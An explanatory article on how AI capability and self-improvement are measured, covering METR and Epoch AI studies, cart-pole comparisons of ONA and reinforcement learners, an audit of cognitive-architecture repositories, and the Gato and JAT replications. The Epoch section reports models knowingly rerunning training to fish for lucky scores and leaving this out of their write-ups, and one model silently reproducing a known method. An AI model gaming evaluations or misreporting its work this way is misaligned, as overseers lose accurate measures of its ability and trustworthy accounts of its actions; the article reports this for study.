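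Researchers can avoid choosing a scale by measuring time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, did this for people working with AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Stretching one part of the scoring scale would not change this figure, because it depends only on when the two groups reach the same level. Researchers could similarly count the iterations or dollars that two self-improving agents need to reach 50%, as long as both reach it.

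Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes measuring the rate of improvement at each moment and calls it the self-improvement coefficient, κ:

κ = dF/dt

Here F is the system's score on a fixed set of tests and t is time, so κ is close to Wang's S′. On SWE-bench, the DGM's best score rose by 30 points over 80 iterations, an average of about 0.38 points per iteration. However, the best score so far can never fall, so κ calculated from it cannot be negative even if most new agents are worse than their parents.

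Chojecki divides each update of a system into three steps: a generator produces candidates, a verifier scores them and an updater changes the system accordingly. In simplified notation, the expected gain from one update is:

Expected gain ≈ ηG − η²N/2

η is the size of the update, G reflects how steeply the score rises in the best direction, and N combines the curvature of the score with the noise from the generator and verifier. If G is 0.04 and N is 0.4, an update of size 0.1 gains 0.002 on average, but an update of size 0.3 loses 0.006. The harm from noise grows with the square of the update, so a system with an unreliable verifier has to take smaller steps. This reasoning suits a neural network that adjusts its weights slightly. It applies less well to the DGM, where a single edit can add a whole new feature.

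Chojecki would count a system as AGI if it showed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, with κ above zero, across diverse tests. But no score can exceed 100%, so κ on a fixed test must eventually shrink towards zero, even if the system is still learning things the test doesn't cover. A positive κ also doesn't show that the system produced the gain itself, since ordinary training under human direction raises scores too. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure κ for any actual system.

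METR has estimated a rate of this kind for a whole company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. The estimate addresses whether progress is speeding up, but the system that improved includes the company's staff and computers as well as its models.

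### Can a model invent a training method?

The DGM never changed its language model, because training a new one takes so much computing power. Full recursive self-improvement would include that step. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the term for AI research that AI systems carry out without needing human intervention.

The research group Epoch AI tested one part of self-improvement by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent method from human researchers that neither model had seen. Many training methods give a model a single number for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages,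 which it converts into a much more detailed training signal (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

Epoch expressed each result as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35%. But its method slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Sol's small gain also seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

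Both models also gamed the measure. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's average. Epoch excluded the gains from these reruns.

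Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its own write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model fully matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Coming up with the idea is therefore not the only obstacle, since these models also had trouble implementing it.

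This contamination makes it hard to track progress. Astra's higher score cannot show that it is more inventive than Sol, because Sol had to come up with a method, while Astra could reproduce one from its training data. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, scores novelty separately from performance, which would help distinguish a rebuilt method from a new one. Epoch could also choose a newer paper for each generation of models. But one paper's method may be much easier to match than another's, so Epoch would have to run the older models on the new task as well to compare the generations.

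### What a fair comparison must fix

A comparison of two self-improving designs should give both the same base model for writing modifications and for attempting tasks. Otherwise, readers could mistake a gap between models, like the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, for a difference between designs. Both designs should also start from the same agent, or at least from equally good ones.

The computing budget covers both the search and each task in the final test. Two designs that run the same number of iterations may use different amounts of computing power, because one may run many more experiments per iteration. A useful control is to give the original agent the whole budget and let it attempt each task repeatedly, to see whether rewriting its code was a better use of that computing power.

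The number of evaluations needs a separate limit, because a design that tests 80 agents has more chances of a lucky score than one that tests 20, even if it spends no more money. Each team should therefore pick its final agent on validation tasks and run it on held-out tasks that the search did not use.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on paper review and robot rewards. Every method had 100 iterations and five runs, with separate tasks for the final test. In the robot experiment the test was a substantially different problem. The agents practised designing rewards for walking forward, and then had to design one for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which works best if the robot learns to jump. These are the median test scores:

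| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than both ablations and the original DGM, but their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. In this experiment, the clearest benefit of an editable improvement procedure was that nobody had to adapt it to each new kind of task.

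## Cognitive architectures: a shared pole-balancing test and an audit of 59 systems

Hyperagents and the DGM are closely related, so researchers could give them the same language model, budget and tasks. Architectures from different schools have much less in common. NARS, for example, stores statements and draws conclusions from them, while a reinforcement learner adjusts numbers that determine how it acts. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) gave both kinds of system the same small control problem, then changed the problem once the systems had learned it.

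### Reversing the controls

In the cart-pole task, a cart with a pole hinged to its top slides along a track. The learner pushes the cart left or right fifty times per simulated second to keep the pole upright. A trial ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Eberding and colleagues considered the task learned once a system averaged 195 steps (just under four seconds) per trial over 100 consecutive trials.

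In the basic version of the experiment, the learner first mastered the normal task. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that a command to push left pushed right. Once the learner had mastered the reversed controls, the researchers restored the original ones. The physics never changed, so a learner that recognised the reversal could swap its two commands, while one that carried on as before would push the wrong way every time.

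The researchers tested OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS designed for practical use, and four reinforcement learners. The Q-learner, like those in the AIQ test, keeps its value estimates in a table. The double deep Q-network (DDQN) uses neural networks instead. The policy-gradient learner adjusts its behaviour directly, and the actor-critic does the same while also learning to estimate future rewards.

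| Learner | Input | Actions | Runs | After the controls changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 2,592 categories | 2 | 30 | Met the standard sooner each time |
| DDQN | Exact measurements | 2 | 30 | Met the standard sooner each time |
| Policy gradient | Exact measurements | 2 | 30 | Needed long retraining |
| Actor-critic | Exact measurements | 2 | 10 | Needed long retraining |
| ONA | 256 categories | 3 | 5 | Ended near its original level |

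Every learner's performance collapsed when the controls reversed, but which recovered best is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, while according to its discussion, the Q-learner and DDQN met the success standard faster after each change. ONA therefore looks best on level of performance, and the other two on speed of relearning. The two statements are hard to reconcile because the paper presents the results as curves, without a table of recovery times.

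Eberding and colleagues think the Q-learner and DDQN relearned quickly because they never stopped exploring, while the policy-gradient and actor-critic learners refine their current behaviour and so had to unlearn it first. A further test of the actor-critic supports this. It trained for 250 trials with normal controls, then for 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 with reversed ones. The longer it trained with reversed controls, the worse it did when the normal ones were restored.

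In another version, the learner received an extra input indicating which controls were in force. This helped DDQN, the actor-critic and ONA, the three learners for which the paper shows results. The same pole angle requires a push to the left in one phase and to the right in the other, so without the extra input, no fixed rule for turning observations into actions can work in both. A learner with no memory of recent events has to overwrite one rule with the other. Some of the apparent forgetting in the basic version may therefore be due to missing information. *NS-Gym* (2025), a later toolkit for testing agents in changing environments, also includes cart-pole experiments with and without notice of a change.

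The Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner never met the success standard when they had the signal. Eberding and colleagues suspect the cause was the learners' settings, which stayed the same in every version. The signal also doubles the size of the Q-learner's table, so half of the table would have been empty when the reversed phase began, and the Q-learner would already have been exploring less by then.

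The researchers conclude that an adaptive system should predict what will happen next as well as how much reward it will get, so that it can detect a change when a prediction fails. It should also identify what has stayed the same and explore more when its surroundings become unfamiliar. They argue that a system that detects a change should relearn at least as fast as it first learned, because at worst it could start from scratch. This is a reasonable design goal, although the experiment did not test any of these mechanisms separately.

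### ONA and Q-learning on seven tasks

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) compares ONA with a Q-learner on seven tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps on each. The Q-learner did better at walking past a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, which came in two sizes, each with and without slippery ice. On slippery ice, where an agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time, the Q-learner never succeeded reliably. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon judge the two systems comparable on average and consider ONA especially promising where outcomes are partly random.

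The way each system learns may explain the result on ice. A Q-learner updates its estimate of an action's value like this:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next, and α is the learning rate. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon set α to 0.7, so the last two results make up 91% of each estimate. When results depend on luck, the estimate fluctuates.

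ONA attaches two numbers to each belief:

Frequency = positive evidence / total evidence

Confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + 1)

If an action has worked three times out of four, the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.8. Each new result counts for less as evidence accumulates, which suits slippery ice better than a reversal of the controls. After 99 confirmations, it would take 99 contradictions to bring a belief's frequency down to 0.5, so something else in ONA must have helped it recover in the cart-pole test.

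A lower learning rate might have let the Q-learner succeed on the frozen-lake task. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon accept that other settings could have changed the result, but they wanted one configuration for all seven tasks and chose the one with the best average performance. That choice is sensible for a test of generality. The comparison supports the claim that ONA needs less adjustment from task to task, but not the broader claim that reasoning systems handle randomness better than Q-learning does.

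The two systems also received different feedback. The Q-learner received every reward and penalty, while ONA received a signal only when it completed the task. In the frozen lake tasks, only reaching the goal earns a reward, so both systems received nearly the same feedback. In the cliff and taxi tasks, the Q-learner also received penalties that ONA did not. This difference matches the pattern of results and may partly explain it.

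*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* compares ONA with Q-learning on Space Invaders, Pong and a grid robot. The two did about equally well when the current observation contained everything relevant to what would happen next, and ONA did better when some of that information was missing. Some is also missing in the reversed cart-pole task without a signal, so ONA's good final phase there is consistent with this finding.

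### Why even a small task was hard to make fair

ONA and the Q-learner cannot use exact measurements, so the researchers divided the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation into ranges. ONA got four ranges for each measurement, or 256 combinations, with boundaries close to the balanced position. The Q-learner got 12 ranges for the angle and six for each of the others, or 2,592 combinations, but its six speed ranges evenly divided the span from −20 to 20 metres per second. A cart that fails after moving 2.4 metres would rarely reach the outer four, so the Q-learner's speed input probably indicated little more than the cart's direction. ONA's ranges separated slow from fast at 0.3 metres per second.

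Whoever sets these boundaries gives the system background knowledge about which differences matter. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that the Q-learner's ranges gave it knowledge that other learners lacked, which may be one reason it adapted well. ONA's ranges must have helped it in the same way.

In Flappy Bird, the encoding put the Q-learner at a disadvantage. ONA received both the distance to the next pipe and the bird's height relative to the gap, for example 138 and −4. The Q-learner received only the sum of their absolute values, 142. The sum would be the same if the height were +4, so it didn't show whether the bird was above or below the gap. The Q-learner still did better than ONA. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon say a better encoding may exist, and it would presumably widen the Q-learner's lead.

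The systems also differ in whether they must act at every step, and each way of handling this changes the problem for at least one of them. ONA does not have to act at every step, so Eberding and colleagues gave it a third option, applying no force, that the other learners lacked. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon kept the original set of actions and picked one at random whenever ONA suggested none, which also helped ONA explore. They report that an earlier comparison had instead given the Q-learner an extra action that did nothing.

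There is also no obvious way to count training. A cart-pole trial lasts until the learner fails, so 100 trials of 10 steps give it 20 seconds of simulated experience, while 100 trials of 195 steps give it six and a half minutes. Two learners that recover in the same number of trials may therefore have had very different amounts of practice. Counting steps would fix this but would not equalise computation, since a Q-learner updates one table entry per step while a reasoning system may draw many conclusions.

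Tuning effort is perhaps the hardest thing to match across systems. Eberding and colleagues adjusted each reinforcement learner until it could do the original task reliably, then kept its settings fixed for the tests. ONA has no learning rate or exploration rate of the usual kind to adjust. This is a practical advantage, but ONA's developers had already put work into choosing its default behaviour, and neither comparison includes that work.

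The number of runs differed too. Eberding and colleagues ran ONA only five times because they considered it deterministic, but they also say it starts with semi-random exploration. More runs would have shown how much its recovery varied.

### The case for a theory of tasks

An aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means, because physics relates wind to flight. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) argues that AI researchers have no comparable theory of tasks. They choose tasks case by case and cannot say how two tasks relate. A task theory would let them compare systems that had taken different tests, for example a DARPA driving system and a system that plays StarCraft.

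The theory would describe a world by its variables, their possible values, a starting state, the rules by which they change and any relations that always hold. A task gives the agent states to reach and states to avoid. The description includes the agent's sensors and motors but leaves out its mind, to keep properties of the task separate from properties of the learner. Reversing the cart's controls, for example, changes only the rule that sets the direction of the force.

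Thórisson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has 10 units of energy and must travel 8 units of distance without friction. At full power, it uses all its energy in the first second, coasts the rest of the way and arrives after 2.9 seconds. At a power of 0.15, it takes 9.9 seconds and has 8.5 units of energy left. An experimenter can calculate both results in advance and use them as a standard for judging a learner's time and energy use. Adding wind or a noisier sensor produces a related task.

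Thórisson and colleagues also suggest measuring what share of all possible action sequences would succeed, which is the chance of success for an agent acting at random. If that share is one in eight for each of two tasks, it is one in 64 for doing both in a row. Researchers can count every sequence only for very small tasks, since 195 steps of pole-balancing, with two possible actions at each step, allow about 5 × 10⁵⁸ sequences. Thórisson and colleagues therefore propose building larger tasks from small ones with known properties. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presented an early framework for doing this.

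Thórisson and colleagues acknowledged that the theory did not yet exist. Leaving out the learner's mind also limits what the theory could explain, because a task's difficulty depends on what the learner already knows. In *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure based only on a task's physical properties, which researchers would combine with a learner's knowledge to calculate difficulty. They left open how the way a learner represents knowledge affects the measure. The same problem arose in the cart-pole test, where one physical task became 256 situations for ONA and 2,592 for the Q-learner.

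Even a perfect description of the task would not show which part of a system produced its score. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which also use information about the system's internal workings. The cart-pole test was black-box, so finding out which part of ONA helped it recover would have required removing or replacing parts one at a time.

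### A census of 59 repositories

Many newer projects surround a language model with modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as a theory of mind or a global workspace (a shared store that broadcasts selected information to the other modules). *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons often treat memory, planning and reflection as feature labels, which obscures how an agent runs. *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the documentation of such projects at least points to real code.

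The researchers searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three stars and "cognitive architecture" in their name, description or topics. They excluded copies, archived projects, tutorials, lists and datasets. They found 88 projects, downloaded the 60 with the most stars and successfully scanned 59. The paper describes all 59 as language-model systems, although the published selection rules do not require a project to use a language model.

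A program then extracted every Python file path from each project's main documentation and checked whether the file existed. It never ran the code, so the census would count a file as present even if it did nothing. It would also miss any working module whose path wasn't in the documentation.

| Result | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives no Python file paths | 13 | 22% |
| Every path leads to a file | 21 | 36% |
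| At least one path leads nowhere | 25 | 42% |

Among the 25 projects with missing files, the median share of missing paths was 8%, but six projects lacked more than 20% and the worst lacked 79.5%. Neither a project's popularity nor how often its documentation used cognitive-science terms predicted the share of missing files. Only one of the 59 projects included executable tests that could disprove its claims.

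Chen and colleagues also searched the projects' histories for the 186 missing paths. In 159 cases (85.5%), no visible version of the project had ever contained the file, so outdated documentation explains only a minority. They infer that developers mostly described modules they hoped to build. However, one project supplied 66 of the 159, and without it the share falls to about 78%. A check of 206 extracted paths from 20 projects also found seven that were never meant as modules, such as placeholders and outside files, so the extraction was 96.6% precise. The paper reports no measure of agreement between independent coders, but this matters less than in most surveys because simple rules settled 194 of the 206 cases.

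The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before downloading the projects, but later decisions affected the results. They predicted that at least half of the projects would have missing files. The share was 42% when they counted the 13 projects without paths as having no missing files, and 54% when they left those projects out. They chose the first method before scoring the hypothesis and published both figures. The second figure seems more informative, because a project that gives no paths has not passed the check.

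They also examined established cognitive architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, and found no missing files in any of them. After the main analysis, they increased this group from three to five, which lowered the p-value from 0.109 to 0.059. Five projects picked at random from the main sample would all have had no missing files about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the older tradition documents its code better. The census covers only one site and one programming language, and because it focuses on popular projects, it may not represent the rest.

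### From finding a module to crediting it

An earlier audit, *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 25 named modules in a single system. Language-model agents read the code and traced where each module's result went. The results of 18 modules never reached the system's output. The other seven had at most a partial connection, such as a decorative text label, and none influenced what the system did next. Nobody measured how consistently the agents reached their verdicts, but experiments on 11 of the modules contradicted none of those verdicts.

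The global workspace, for example, gave the same score of 0.3867 to 200 different sets of contents. Another module calculated how a controller should move between states and then discarded the result. When the researchers altered that calculation, the output stayed identical to the last bit. A good benchmark score from this system would therefore be no evidence for either mechanism.

A module can fail even when the idea behind it is sound. The system's planner solved 1 of 36 test problems as shipped and all 36 after the researchers repaired five defects in the surrounding code. The researchers wrote these problems themselves, so the result shows that the repair worked, not that the planner is better than others. It also illustrates the difference between an architecture and a program that implements it, a distinction that de los Riscos and colleagues build into their formal framework.

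An experimenter who wants to credit a module with part of a score has to find the module, check that its result reaches the output, and then compare the system with and without it. The first step may fail if the project's documentation points to missing files. If nobody can locate the module or switch it off, the score can be credited only to the whole system.

Switching a module off can also give a misleading picture of what it contributes. The audited system's "holographic memory" retrieved the right synonym 5% of the time, no better than chance, but it reset the random-number generator it shared with the rest of the program. In one test, this shifted an unrelated component's output from 0.32 to 0.54. Removing the memory could therefore change the system's behaviour even though the memory was useless. A safer experiment would use the same random numbers in both versions, or replace the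 module with a simpler one, as researchers later did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

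## Gato and its open reconstruction: replicating a single network for many tasks

Many projects in the GitHub census named a separate module for each mental function. DeepMind's Gato, introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), instead used one neural network with one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Newer systems have since overtaken it, but Gato is still a good example of how hard it is for people outside the original laboratory to check a broad result.

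### Turning everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues therefore had to turn every kind of input and output into tokens:

- They split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and listed these row by row.
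- They wrote each button press as a whole number below 1,024.
- They squeezed joint positions and motor forces into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted them into 1,024 equal bins.

For each moment of a game, the sequence holds what the agent observes, then a separator, then the action. Training minimises this quantity:

Loss = −Σ m × log(probability the network gave to the correct token)

Here m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato learned to generate text and actions but not to predict its next observations. It produces action tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into button presses or motor commands.

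Gato learned almost all its control skills by imitating specialist agents, most of them trained on a single task. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's score. They chose a network size of 1.18 billion parameters so that Gato could control a real robot arm 20 times a second. It could process only 1,024 tokens at once, which in some visual tasks covered just a few moments of play. By default, the researchers started each control test by showing Gato part of a successful demonstration.

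### What the 604 tasks included

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks and reported that it scored above half of the expert level on more than 450 of them. Their list of control tasks adds up to 596, and the other eight are apparently the text and image datasets, which have no expert score. Gato passed that level on about three quarters of the tasks, whether or not those eight are counted.

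This count depends heavily on one set of tasks. DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D navigation levels, supplied 254 of the 596 control tasks, and Gato averaged 91.4% of expert performance there. It averaged 30.9% on Atari and 26.3% on a set of movement tasks it had to do from images alone. Reed and colleagues published average scores for 12 groups of simulated tasks. The overall average is 65% if each group counts equally and 76% if each task does.

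Gato beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, it did so in 44. Sharing one network among hundreds of tasks may have reduced Gato's Atari performance. But Atari also made up less than a fifth of Gato's training mixture, so the Atari-only network may have done better because it trained on more Atari data.

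### When unrelated training data helped or hurt

A network trained on many tasks might learn a new one faster, which is a form of forward transfer. Reed and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of Gato (364 million parameters) and four tasks kept out of its training data. They pretrained one copy on all the other data, one on tasks from the same domain and one on text and images only, and left a fourth untrained. They then trained each copy on each new task with between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations.

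On two tasks without images, swinging up a pole and assembling parts with a simulated robot arm, pretraining on all the data worked best. Pretraining on only text and images gave no benefit on the pole task and made the assembly task harder to learn. It did help in a DeepMind Lab task about collecting apples in the right order, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural, though pretraining on other DeepMind Lab levels was enough to approach the maximum score. In the Atari game Boxing, the copy without pretraining seemed to do best, so even pretraining on other Atari games didn't help.

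The robot results were also mixed. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the full Gato succeeded 60% of the time on a real arm, while a simpler imitation learner trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already been trained to stack red on blue with the same kind of arm. In simulated stacking, a version pretrained only on stacking data did better overall than one pretrained on everything. These experiments support the idea that related experience helps, but they give much less support to the idea that more variety always helps.

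### How an expert-normalised score works

Raw scores from different games cannot be averaged sensibly, because a good score is 20 in one game and 300,000 in another. Researchers therefore rescale them:

Normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (expert's score − random player's score)

Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0% and the expert gets 100%. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) published the raw scores for JAT, their open system modelled on Gato, in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. In the game Asterix, JAT scored 800, a random player 210 and the expert 3,699.6. JAT was therefore 590 points above random and the expert 3,489.6 above, which gives JAT 17%.

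The expert in this case was weak. Gallouédec and colleagues note that an earlier specialist, R2D2, scored 999,153.3 in Asterix. The table shows how a three-game average changes if R2D2 is used as the expert, or if the random player's score in Pitfall is a hypothetical −20 instead of the −229.4 they used.

| Game | JAT's raw score | Original baselines | R2D2 as Asterix expert | Random Pitfall score of −20 |
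|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 800.0 | 17% | 0.06% | 17% |
| Boxing | 90.1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Pitfall | −6.7 | 98% | 98% | 72% |
| **Average** | | **69%** | **63%** | **60%** |

JAT's play is the same in all three columns. Its 98% in Pitfall is also less impressive than it looks, because the expert averaged −1.4, less than a tenth of the human score. In Bowling, the expert did worse than the random player (20.4 against 23.1), so the formula would have given JAT 26% for also doing worse than random. Gallouédec and colleagues therefore left that game out.

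The two projects also defined the expert score differently. Gato's was the best average that the specialist sustained over a long run of episodes, while JAT's was the average over the whole dataset. Gato's definition gives a higher expert score whenever a specialist's scores fluctuate.

### Why published Atari scores were hard to compare

The original Atari test software was fully deterministic. Every game started in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of presses without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with an agent called the Brute, which records everything it has tried and replays the best sequence so far.

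They then introduced sticky actions. At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This soon disrupts a memorised sequence of actions, but an agent that responds to what is on the screen can adjust.

| Agent | Asterix, deterministic | Asterix, sticky | Space Invaders, deterministic | Space Invaders, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
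| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN (a neural-network Q-learner) | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute went from first place to last in both games. The effect was smaller for ordinary learners. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework that includes several Atari agents, found that sticky actions usually lowered scores and occasionally raised them, but that the main differences between the two agents it compared remained.

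Machado and colleagues list many other settings that varied between papers. Some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, and others when the game was over. Some measured training in episodes and others in frames. Some reported the best version of an agent found during training rather than the last, and some tuned their settings on the same games they used for the final test. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) adds that many earlier agents could use only the actions that had an effect in the current game, while others had to choose among all 18.

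Neither Reed and colleagues nor Gallouédec and colleagues say whether they used sticky actions. Newer tests involve similar choices. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games, allows at most 100 actions per task and, like AI GameStore, pauses play while a model computes its next action.

### Rebuilding Gato from public parts

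DeepMind described Gato's design and training settings in detail, but outsiders did not have its weights, much of its data or the specialist agents that had produced the demonstrations. They also lacked the random and expert scores used to calculate the published percentages. The task list was incomplete too, and Gallouédec and colleagues could not identify seven of the 46 BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows written instructions in a grid world.

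A team mainly at Hugging Face rebuilt what it could of Gato. It trained a new specialist agent for each of 57 Atari games, 50 robot-arm tasks and 11 simulated bodies, and used an existing program to generate demonstrations for 39 BabyAI tasks. It added public text and image data, trained one network on all the data, and released the code, the data, the specialists and the finished model.

JAT deliberately differs from Gato. It has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters and trained for about nine days on eight graphics processors, whereas Gato trained for four days on a 16-by-16 grid of Google's specialised chips. JAT uses only two units for each moment of play, one for the observation and one for the action, whereas Gato uses many tokens. This lets JAT look back over 19 times as many moments in Atari. JAT also receives the reward as part of each observation, needs no demonstration at the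 start and learns to predict its next observation.

These are the average normalised scores for the four domains that Gallouédec and colleagues compared. The last column gives the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Domain | Gato, mean | JAT, mean | JAT, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 30.9% | 31.1% | 14.1% |
| BabyAI | 93.2% | 86.2% | 99.0% |
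| Meta-World (robot arm) | 87.0% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Simulated bodies (different tasks) | 63.6% | 73.6% | 84.8% |

On Atari, the two means look almost identical, but JAT's falls by more than half when the few games on which it scored very well are excluded. JAT's mean may also be too high, because the game-by-game scores in the same paper average only about 25% over the 55 games with a usable score. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In BabyAI, excluding the extremes raises JAT's average because it leaves out the few tasks that JAT mostly failed.

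Gallouédec and colleagues advise "great caution" in comparing these percentages with Gato's. The two systems differ in architecture, size, data, experts, tasks and scoring baselines, and some of these differences could cancel out. For example, weaker experts would raise JAT's percentages, while its smaller size would presumably lower them. The near-tie on Atari and the gap on Meta-World therefore neither confirm nor refute Gato's result. JAT shows independently that a fairly small network can imitate specialists in several very different domains, but its language skills were poor. Given the prompt "My favorite book is", it wrote "a book by the author of the book."

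The project's smaller experiments may be more useful for comparing architectures because they hold most things fixed. On six tasks, also training the model to predict observations raised the score from 94.5% to 99.1% when this objective had a small weight, but too much weight seemed to slow learning. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot agent built on Gato's architecture, also reports a benefit from predicting future images, though it encodes them differently. Gato was trained without such an objective, and the evidence that it helps does not depend on matching Gato's scores.

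### MultiNet: testing newer models on unfamiliar tasks

By 2025, outsiders could download and test some generalist models. Many were vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and produce robot movements. MultiNet is a series of open benchmarks for such models. *An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite for the Evaluation and Adaptation* (2025) describes its evaluation software and training data.

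*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang et al., 2025) tested five models on recordings of experts playing 16 simple video games. The models were two versions of GPT-4 and the robot models OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of π0. At each step, a model had to predict the expert's next action. The researchers calculated how often each model got each possible action right, then averaged these rates. OpenVLA scored highest, typically 9–12%.

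Most of the games had 9 or 10 possible actions, so random guessing would score about 10–11%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of skill. The robot models' lead, which the researchers attribute to robust architectural design, could also come from the software that adapted each model to the games. This software forced OpenVLA's outputs into the valid range, while GPT-4o and the π0 variant gave invalid answers more than 80% of the time in some games. OpenVLA's outputs also clustered in the middle of its range, which usually translated to "do nothing", and the recordings seem to overrepresent that action. Both π0 models received zeros in place of the extra camera views and joint readings they were designed to use.

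Scoring against recordings can also penalize a move that differs from the expert's but is just as good. The first MultiNet paper, *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models on Robotic Learning Tasks* (2024), already included plans for tests in which models would act for themselves. Gato had trained on the same 16 games and reached 60.8% of the expert level, but it did so by playing them, so its results can't be compared with scores against recordings.

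*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, December 2025) tested GPT-5, π0 and Magma, a model trained for both software and robots. The tasks included physical common sense, questions about 3D scenes, cooperative cooking and robot control. None of the three models did well on every task. Magma often answered questions with screen coordinates. On language tasks, π0 scored close to zero and kept repeating the fragment "increa".

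π0 has no text output of its own, so Guruprasad and colleagues moved its internal weights into the language model it was built from and kept that model's old output layer. The combination produced gibberish, and they conclude that robot training had destroyed π0's ability to use language. But robot training did nothing to keep π0's weights compatible with that layer, so some of the knowledge could survive in a form that the layer cannot decode. Briefly retraining only the output layer would help to settle this.

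GPT-5 also needed an adapter. It had the lowest error on robot control, even though it was the only one of the three models not trained on robot actions. But its instructions included the minimum, maximum and average of many of the movements it had to predict, and a model can keep its error fairly low by staying near the average. Magma could not directly produce commands for a robot dog with 12 joints, so it had to write them as text, and its errors there were exceptionally high. Guruprasad and colleagues blame architecture and training for such failures, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of architecture, training and adapters because all three differed between models.

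### What newer projects release

Access to weights lets outsiders run new tests on a model, but they also need the training data to find out why it behaves as it does.

| System | Weights public | Training data public |
|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | No | Partly |
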